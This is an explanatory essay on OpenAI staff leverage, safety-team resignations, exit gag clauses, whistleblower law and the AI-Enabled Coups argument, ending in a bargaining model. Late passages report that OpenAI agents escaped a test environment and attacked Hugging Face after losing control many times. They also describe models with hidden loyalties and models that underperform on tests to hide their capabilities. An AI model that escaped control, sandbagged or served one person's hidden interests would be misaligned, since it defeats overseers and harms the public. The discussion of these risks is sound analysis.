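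The letter began to circulate on Monday 20 November. Its signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to the text in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). They first wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI and join the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary", then that they would do so "imminently" unless the whole board resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 500 people had signed when the letter became public that morning. By the end of the day the letter had 747 signatures, at a company with some 770 employees, The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* reported, though the Associated Press could not confirm that every signatory was an employee.

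Sutskever was among them. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote that morning, in a post quoted in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). He had spent most of the weekend off the internet and had not known at first about Microsoft's plan to take in the staff. He was one of the four board members who had dismissed Altman, and he did not resign from the board even as he threatened to quit OpenAI unless the whole board, including himself, stepped down.

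The other three were still holding out on Monday night. A person close to the negotiations told the Financial Times that they were ready to test whether employees would really leave. The three settled late on Tuesday, 21 November, Pacific time. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither regained his board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, although the staff had demanded that every director leave. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce whom the signatories had suggested, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Altman also agreed to an investigation into his conduct.

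### Why the board gave way

About 97% of OpenAI's employees signed, compared with roughly 5% of Alphabet's for the Maven letter. The directors could have replaced a few dissenters, or made an example of them as Google later did over Nimbus, but they could not fire almost everyone and still have a company. Having so many signatures therefore protected the employees who signed as well as strengthening their threat.

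The signatories also had an unusually good outside option. People who resign normally have to weigh a new job against losing their colleagues, but Microsoft offered to take the whole group, with its leader. Court filings described in Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files* show that a day after the dismissal, Microsoft had papers ready to register a new subsidiary, which could absorb the team at a cost of about $25 billion. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, quoting The Information, traces that figure to Lightcap, who texted Nadella and Altman that paying employees for their OpenAI equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. Other companies were recruiting too, and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the salaries of OpenAI's researchers.

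The directors had much worse alternatives. Two technology executives reportedly turned down the chief executive job before Shear accepted it. Over the weekend the board also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run the combined company, but the talks quickly ended because of practical obstacles. Sutskever testified that the other directors had been far more open to the idea than he was. After his deposition was released, Toner wrote that he was wrong about the others' support and that she had not arranged the call, the Marketing AI Institute reported.

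OpenAI's value lay mostly in the people who were threatening to leave. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*). This board might not have found that prospect decisive, though most boards would. Executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. As Sutskever recalled it, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. The signatories quoted a similar remark against the board, but it was a defensible reading of the directors' duty, since they were entitled to let the company fail if they believed it had become dangerous.

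Microsoft's offer weakened that argument. If the staff had left, the same people would have kept building the same technology under Altman, at a company with no nonprofit above it. Nadella testified that Microsoft's position in the technology would have survived OpenAI's collapse: "It all just doesn't disappear." Even directors willing to destroy OpenAI for the sake of safety would therefore have gained no safety by doing so. This probably influenced them more than the prospect of financial ruin, although that is an inference from the choices they had left.

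Management and investors also sided with the employees, which had not happened in any of the earlier protests. By Monday, venture capitalists were exploring legal action, and Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, had called on Shear to quit. Nobody can cleanly separate the letter's effect from this other pressure. However, the directors had no duty to investors. They could lawfully have ignored investors' demands as long as OpenAI had people and computers to work with, but the staff were threatening to leave.

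No one knows whether the employees who signed the letter would have left. It promised them jobs at Microsoft but did not mention compensation for the shares they would lose, so they could reasonably have hoped never to have to carry out the threat. The threat was believable because OpenAI without Altman already looked like a poor place to stay.

### Why people signed

The explanation staff gave most publicly was loyalty. Several of them, including Murati, posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman answered many of the posts with hearts. But public displays during a campaign are weak evidence of what people privately think, and Altman was involved in the campaign. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports that he and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In text messages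 that came out at the trial, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter.

Because the directors stayed silent, that account went almost unanswered. The signatories complained that the board had never provided evidence for its allegations, and Nadella said in court that he had never got clarity about them either. Yet there was evidence, and much of it came from Murati, a signatory who had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. In her testimony for Musk's lawsuit, she described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). She also said that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026)).

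Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much those conversations had contributed to the dismissal. In Toner's account, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had spoken up, fewer employees might have signed the letter. But better information might not have changed the outcome, because Murati and Sutskever certainly had it and signed anyway.

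Peer pressure is harder to document. The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed Sutskever to change his position over the weekend. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. That fear would have been reasonable, because once about 500 colleagues had signed, adding a name carried almost no risk, while anyone who held back might soon be working for a reinstated Altman who could see that they had not signed. The rise from about 500 to 747 names within a day is consistent with peer pressure, but also with people waking up and reading their messages.

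OpenAI's employees also had a financial interest in Altman's return. They were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that key employees' stakes would have been worth $10 million or more. The Information reported on 18 November that three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the deal to happen, at least at that price. It then reported that the sale looked safe again because staff were working to bring Altman back. By Monday, Fortune (2023) considered the sale "as good as dead" without him. The plan for investors to buy up to $1 billion of stock revived as soon as he returned, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported its completion in February.

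Almost everyone who signed therefore had a financial reason to want Altman back, but that does not prove it was their main reason. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $4 billion by Lightcap's figures, said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing it. He told the court that he had signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reports that he called his reversal a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had signed because she feared that everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

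People tend to remember their motives favorably, especially under oath, but Campbell's account shows that employees could sign the letter without having confidence in Altman. Some may have signed because the only alternative on offer, which Microsoft had created, was worse.

### A check on the board, or the end of one

Supporters of the revolt can argue that the staff checked a board that had used its power badly. Shear, whom the directors had chosen, wrote that they had handled the removal "very badly". In his deposition Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and conceded that he had relied on second-hand knowledge. His memo named people who could confirm its claims, but he had not spoken to several of them and knew of no director who had. The law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal".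 It seems healthy that someone can overrule four people who dismiss a chief executive on evidence they have barely tested and then refuse to explain themselves.

Critics reply that the staff disabled the only body with the formal power to restrain Altman. Toner testified that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She had earlier accused him of withholding information about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and of giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes. If even part of this is true, the directors were doing the job OpenAI's structure gave them. The day after the settlement, a commentary in Fortune (2023) judged that "the money won" and that the episode would take OpenAI further from its safety-first roots.

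The choice of new directors supports the critics. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella acknowledged in court that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates and vetoed at least two, though he described Microsoft's input as suggestions. Altman took part in the discussion. GeekWire found that one of the candidates was Diane Greene, who had announced the end of Google's Maven contract in 2018, and that Microsoft's chief technology officer responded with a "strong, strong no". Altman, whom the board was supposed to supervise, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, therefore both helped choose the new directors. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. According to The New Yorker, the investigators' findings were never released as a full written report.

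Both sides can be right, since a board can have good grounds for a decision and still carry it out badly. Later testimony has made the directors' complaints look better founded than they seemed in 2023, when almost nobody outside the boardroom knew what they were. But much of that testimony comes from people who had fallen out with Altman, and he denies the central charge, testifying that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (California Insider). In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk said he would appeal. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle who was right in November 2023.

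The critics have the better case on the narrower question of who could restrain Altman afterwards. The nonprofit kept its formal authority, even through the company's restructuring in 2025. But any director who considers dismissing a chief executive now knows that a majority on the board is not enough. The directors had one in 2023 and lost because they had not won over the staff, the executives or the main supplier of computing power.

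### What the staff asked for

The signatories asked for particular people to be in charge. The only change to governance they proposed was to appoint two new independent directors, and they suggested Taylor and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. They did not ask for a board seat for employees, as the organisers of Google's walkout had in 2018, or even for a public account of what Altman had done. They also did not ask for the public to have any say over the values that OpenAI's systems would serve.

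If the same 747 people had instead demanded that a randomly chosen citizens' panel decide how OpenAI's models should behave, they would have been just as hard to replace, and a walkout would have done just as much damage. But they would have been bargaining against Altman, and probably the executives too. Microsoft would have had little reason to hold jobs open for them, the share sale would have given them a reason to keep quiet, and far fewer of them would have agreed on the demand. The week in November shows that OpenAI could not function without its staff, but not that the staff would take a similar risk to give power to outsiders.

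Altman's reinstatement was also an easy concession to make last. He was still running OpenAI when he testified in May 2026, and the staff did not have to do anything more to keep him there, because reinstating him gave power to someone who had strong reasons to keep it. A rule limiting what Altman could do would have needed someone to enforce it after the staff went back to work. Campbell signed because she wanted OpenAI to keep paying attention to safety. The company later closed both of its teams working on long-term safety, and about half of Campbell's team left rather than take another job there.

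## 2024 and 2025: resignations, gag clauses and the first legal protections

Superalignment was the first of the two safety teams to close. OpenAI had set it up in July 2023 because, it said, superintelligent AI could disempower humanity or even wipe it out, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. The company publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team.

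Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on 17 May that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team around the same time. The company described this as integrating the work more deeply with its other research, a change it had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

The team never got the computing power it was promised. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and that its share never came close to 20%. Quartz noted that, according to one of them, OpenAI had not settled whether the pledge meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. A later New Yorker investigation put the share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The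 pledge had probably helped OpenAI recruit researchers who worried about AI, but none of them could enforce it.

The resignations did not get the team its chips or stop OpenAI from closing it. Fortune reported that by late August at least eight more safety researchers had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic. As Hirschman would have predicted, OpenAI had lost the people most likely to object to what it did next. Leike seems to have seen this difficulty, because in his last post, which Goldman (2024) quotes, he told the remaining staff "I am counting on you" and said they could bring about the change in culture the company needed.

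OpenAI did make one change within two weeks, setting up a Safety and Security Committee that Altman was to lead (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). A committee led by the chief executive is a weak check on his own releases. But Altman left it that September, and two states later used it to try to keep OpenAI to its mission. The resignations and the bad press around them probably helped bring the committee about, though OpenAI never said so.

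### The exit agreements

On the day Leike explained his resignation, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox why people who left OpenAI so rarely criticised it. OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity that vested, or became theirs, over several years. Employees who resign normally keep their vested equity, but those leaving OpenAI could lose it if they did not sign an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it, according to Piper's article (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Departing employees had little time to decide, and such terms are fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley (summarised in AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*, 2024).

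OpenAI had another way to apply pressure. The company that held its equity had almost unlimited power, under its incorporation papers, to take back former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so if it excluded employees from its occasional share sales, they might never be able to turn their equity into cash.

An agreement that forbids any mention of itself is hard to expose, because most of the people who know its terms have signed it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign such an agreement, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity to stay free to speak.

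OpenAI backed down in six days. On 18 May Altman wrote that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that on 22 May Vox published documents signed by Altman and other senior executives. They included the incorporation papers, which Altman had signed in April 2023. His signature made his denial harder to accept, though it does not prove he had read them closely. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the clauses. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release people who had already signed it, unless the clause was mutual.

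Few demands by AI staff have succeeded so quickly. One reason is that OpenAI gave up little. If it had really never cancelled anyone's equity, it lost only the silence of its former employees, whereas honouring the computing pledge would have taken chips away from its products. The clause also affected everyone's pay, and a company that pays its staff in equity needs them to trust that they will keep it. Even staff with no interest in Superalignment could expect to leave one day, and six months earlier nearly all employees had threatened to resign while a large share sale depended on the outcome.

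OpenAI's managers also had no good argument for the clause. Business Insider reported that an employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The managers also couldn't argue that a rival would take the work, which is the usual defence of military contracts.

The concession helped staff more than it hurt OpenAI. Hirschman mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives, but people whom OpenAI had released from the clause could leave and then protest, and several did. OpenAI would also find it hard to take back a release it had given in writing, though it could still put a similar clause into new contracts.

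### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI or still did, and two came from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with equity that people had already earned.
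- They would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns about risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

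OpenAI had just conceded much of the first principle. It replied that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. No frontier AI company seems to have accepted all four principles. The last goes furthest, because it would let an employee decide that the company's procedures had failed and then publish its secrets. An employee who was wrong about the danger could do real harm that way, for instance by helping an attacker. The signatories answered that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The 13 signatories, six of them anonymous, had no way to make the companies accept the principles, since they were not threatening to do anything.

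In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employee agreements, the Washington Post reported. They alleged that the agreements had required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards that the law offers whistleblowers. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing reports to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports. The SEC rarely confirms whether it is investigating a company, so it is hard to tell what the complaint achieved there. Senator Chuck Grassley also received the complaint, and the following May he introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

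### The dispute over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit still legally controlled the company after losing its fight with the staff in November 2023. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending that control by turning its commercial arm into an independent public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that the mission depended on the nonprofit's control, and that OpenAI's leaders had stressed this control when recruiting them. The twelve included Rosie Campbell, who had signed the letter for Altman's return, and Kokotajlo.

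Former employees have no work to withhold, so they could offer only evidence. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, whose law governs it, were best placed to use that evidence. Both supervise charities and could go to court to stop the plan. On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI staff, asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control.

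On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta, OpenAI complained of "serious misconceptions".

Former staff may not have made much difference to this. In an October 2025 statement that TipRanks published, Bonta said his office had been investigating OpenAI's plans for a year and a half, so the investigation began well before the former employees' brief. He and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, could also threaten to block the restructuring more credibly than anyone else opposing it. The former employees probably helped mostly by making it awkward for OpenAI to argue that its mission would be safe without the nonprofit, since they could describe what its leaders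 had told them when they joined.

### The terms with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed terms with both states, and the attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead. Most of the terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the new corporation's directors. On safety and security, those directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests and consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the corporation's board.

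OpenAI must also report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission and meet Bonta's officials regularly. The nonprofit must give them 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the corporation's mission or control. Delaware secured much the same commitments, including the nonprofit's continued access to OpenAI's research, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. Delaware's terms also required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, not sit on the corporation's board (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

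Bonta's office can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. These terms make the memorandum much firmer than Google's weapons pledge. But it applies only to the two parties, so employees and members of the public cannot enforce it themselves. The nonprofit also keeps its powers only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board is free to give up. Although the nonprofit's directors owe a duty to the public, the public does not choose them and has no say over the values OpenAI's models serve. Only voters in two American states elect the attorneys general.

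In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the coalition Not For Private Gain judged the new structure contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original plan. In September 2026 it published a check on how OpenAI was complying with the terms (Not For Private Gain, 2026). Kolter had testified that the committee formally requested delays to two models and met no resistance. However, the coalition could find no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had any staff of its own. With about a month left before the deadline, OpenAI had also not yet named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

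The committee's hardest challenge came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. According to the coalition, the public does not know whether anyone told the committee.

Bonta sued the nonprofit and the corporation over the attack on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on the memorandum, and seeks court orders and $2,500 for each violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported a spokesperson's reply that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had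 identified.

An attorney general can bring such a case whether or not OpenAI's employees are willing or able to strike, but needs to know what is happening inside the company. Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Employees are the obvious people to tell him about undisclosed incidents, if the law protects them when they do.

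### What an employee may lawfully report

Suppose an engineer learns that the chief executive has secretly told a few colleagues to train the company's next model to serve the chief executive's interests, even against those of its users. The model is unfinished and nobody has been harmed. Three sets of AI-specific rules, one of them still a bill, might protect the engineer for reporting this.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
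|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Not law |
| Whom it covers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors and suppliers, among others | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Danger from a "catastrophic risk"; breaches of SB 53's safety rules | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law; a poor response to a serious danger; lapses in security |
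| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, some managers and colleagues | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, some managers and colleagues |

Older laws might also protect employees who report the plan, if it is illegal. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of illegal conduct but not of dangers that are still legal. LawAI, a legal research group, wants Congress to fill that gap. A publicly traded company that hid the plan from investors might be committing securities fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff who report such fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. That could cover an engineer at Google, Meta or, since its share sale, Anthropic, but OpenAI has not yet listed its shares.

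SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI safety, covers some dangers that break no law, but it protects few people. *Labor Code section 1107*, as published by Public.Law, protects only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models may not qualify. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The harm can come from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" (FindLaw). A secretly loyal model is not evading its developer if the developer's chief executive gave the order, though a lawyer could argue that it is evading its users. Unauthorised changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can also count as a critical safety incident (National Law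 Review), but the chief executive could say that the changes were authorised.

The engineer's better argument would be that the company had broken SB 53 itself. The law forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that trained a model this way while publishing reassuring safety documents might be doing that. According to the California Legislature's summary, large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But so few people would know about the plan that the chief executive might easily guess who had made the report.

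In Europe the engineer would not need to predict a particular number of deaths, because Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). Protection against retaliation for such reports became automatic only on 2 August 2026 (eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Before then, the EU's AI Office already had an encrypted reporting tool and promised to tell whistleblowers within 14 working days whether it could handle their case. Since August 2026 the Office has also been able to demand documents, examine models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

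The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A model's hidden loyalty to one person would be hard to reconcile with that duty once the model was on the European market. Before then, the Act might not apply, because it exempts research and development. European whistleblower protection is also of limited use to an engineer in San Francisco who works for an American company. Even Google DeepMind's staff in London have to rely on British law, because the UK has left the EU.

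The federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would probably suit the engineer best. It would protect people who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An advanced AI system that secretly obeys one person could well be such a danger. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone acquire cutting-edge AI "by theft or other means", which might include an insider taking a private copy. Employees who won their case would get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

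The bill has some gaps. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object to the wording on failing to respond appropriately, because an employer could claim that almost any response was appropriate. Here, the chief executive might point to an internal review that had approved the training. The bill also does not state that lost equity counts towards compensation, although OpenAI had threatened to take equity away. And it does not protect people who go to the press, which is how OpenAI's exit agreements came to light.

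Even with a good law, it can be hard to show why someone lost their job. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. The bill would require an employee to show only that speaking up was a contributing factor, but it would not presume retaliation just because the dismissal came soon afterwards.

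Congress has not passed the bill, which has sponsors from both parties and has been in a Senate committee since May 2025 (LegisLetter, *S. 1792*). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same measures as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the protections a better chance of a vote. In mid-November Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure from the defence bill (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). Republican senators had blocked attempts in September to fast-track two other AI bills, both on safety (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

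The engineer would have even less protection if the order to change the model's values came from the government. SB 53 does not count lawful federal activity as a source of catastrophic risk, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for defence or national security. If the federal bill became law, the engineer could at least report the plan to a member of Congress instead of the officials who devised it.

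## 2025: the argument that leverage ends when AI does the research

An engineer can report a secret order to change a model's values only if the chief executive needs an engineer to carry it out. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research group Forethought published in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove that need, first inside AI companies and then in governments and armies. The paper is mainly about how a few people might use AI to seize control of a state, but it also explains why AI staff may have leverage only for a while.

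The argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on many other people, any of whom can refuse an order. One of the paper's examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials at the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The third in line dismissed him that evening, but the refusals helped turn the order into a scandal. Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that needing so many other people "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be", whether the project is a coup or a company like Amazon.

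AI would remove that limit if it could do these people's work and would obey one person or a small group. The paper considers systems that beat the best human experts at things like weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and acknowledges that AI in early 2025 was far from this.

### Why AI companies come first

Armies and ministries would probably automate slowly and under scrutiny, but an AI company's executives can automate their own research with few obstacles. They also have strong commercial reasons to do it, so the process can start without anyone plotting anything. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and has it follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers argue successfully that these would hurt productivity, and the engineers lose their standing to object soon afterward,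 when the system replaces them. The system will obey instructions that are unethical but legal, which could include building a hidden loyalty into the next model.

Many researchers now need access to the most powerful models to do their jobs. Davidson and colleagues warn that once AI does those jobs, only senior leaders might have that access, and they could conceal the models' capabilities, even by having a model underperform on tests.

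Employees who build AI also see what their company is doing. A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model today would have to get the order past several of the people who train and test it. If AI did all of that work, even a perfectly drafted whistleblower law would protect nobody, because no employee would know about the order. People who resign in protest also lose sight of what the company does next, so a controller with something to hide might even welcome a mass walkout.

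Human cooperation was never a very reliable check. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power to strengthen a chief executive against his board. AI systems might also report wrongdoing more reliably than frightened employees, if their developers trained them to refuse and report illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, along with security measures that would hold even against senior executives. For now, staff have to build such systems honestly and check that nobody has tampered with them, so the argument gives them a reason to put these protections in place before they are replaced.

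Hadshar also accepts that almost everyone, including many powerful people, would lose from an extreme concentration of power and so has reason to resist it. One of her answers is that AI could make the owners of capital so much richer that many of them stop minding. Employees who hold shares in AI companies could easily be among them.

Lovely made the case directly to researchers in a May 2026 essay, calling them irreplaceable for now and urging them to think about what to do with their leverage while they have it. Lovely thinks they have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a contract with the Pentagon, but does not expect them to stop the effort to automate research, which is what the companies want most.

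### How scarce the researchers are

The argument assumes that researchers are hard to replace now, and pay offers from 2025 are the best-known evidence for this. Meta, which was recruiting for a new superintelligence team, offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years, according to a WIRED report summarised in OODA Loop's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*. It made at least ten very large offers to OpenAI employees. Matt Deitke, who was 24 and had dropped out of university, got a deal reportedly worth $250 million over four years, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). The largest reported offer was up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Meta disputed that figure and called the reports "inaccurate and ridiculous". Such packages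 often consist mostly of stock, so their value depends on the share price.

Lower pay figures may be more informative. A Reuters report carried by Gulf Times found that top researchers at OpenAI regularly received more than $10 million a year and that Google DeepMind had offered some people $20 million. Top engineers at big technology companies averaged about $540,000. Eight people gave Reuters estimates of the number of top researchers, which ranged from a few dozen to about a thousand.

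Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind was also enforcing contract terms that kept some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months after they left, while paying their full salary. Paying people not to work makes sense only if their work would be very valuable to a competitor. But such terms also weaken the threat to leave, since a year without work could use up much of the time in which a researcher's skills are still scarce.

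High pay does not prove that only a few people can do the work. Sam Altman said in August 2025 that companies were betting on a "medium-sized handful of people" to find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence (Ma 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). He thought that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people could probably do this work, and that some companies were chasing "a few shiny names". Altman was losing staff to Meta at the time and had reason to play down their importance, but he may be partly right, because pay also depends on what else a company is buying. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* calls the salaries rational for companies that plan to spend tens of billions of dollars. A researcher who makes slightly better use of that money is worth very high pay, even if a thousand others could eventually learn to do the same.

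Researchers seem to have noticed that their leverage may not last. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported in August that some researchers saw a "narrowing window" in which their expertise commands a premium, because AI might take over more of the work of developing new models. It also reported that Lilian Weng, another Thinking Machines co-founder, was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. A researcher who expects to lose this leverage has an obvious reason to make as much money as possible first, and using the leverage to win something for other people would put some of that money at risk.

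### A simple bargaining model

A small model helps show how long the staff's leverage might last. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose that a share *s* of a company's researchers leave, that replacing the entire research staff would take *T* months, and that the replaceable share of their work is *a*. The company's research is then delayed by *D* months:

D = s × T × (1 − a)

Let *p* be the chance, as controllers see it, that staff will carry out their threat, and *v* the value to controllers of one month's progress. By refusing, controllers expect to lose p × v × D. They concede if this is more than *C*, what the concession would cost them:

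p × v × D > C

Lovely expresses the same idea, writing that staff should aim "to make capitulation cost more than resistance", where capitulation means executives giving in to the Pentagon.

In all four cases below, replacing everyone takes 10 months, the chance that staff act is 0.5, and the concession costs $3 billion.

| Case | Share who leave (s) | Replaceable share (a) | Value of a month (v) | Delay (D) | Value of the threat | Do controllers concede? |
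|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass threat, no automation | 0.9 | 0 | $2 billion | 9 months | $9 billion | Yes |
| Mass threat, half automated | 0.9 | 0.5 | $6 billion | 4.5 months | $13.5 billion | Yes |
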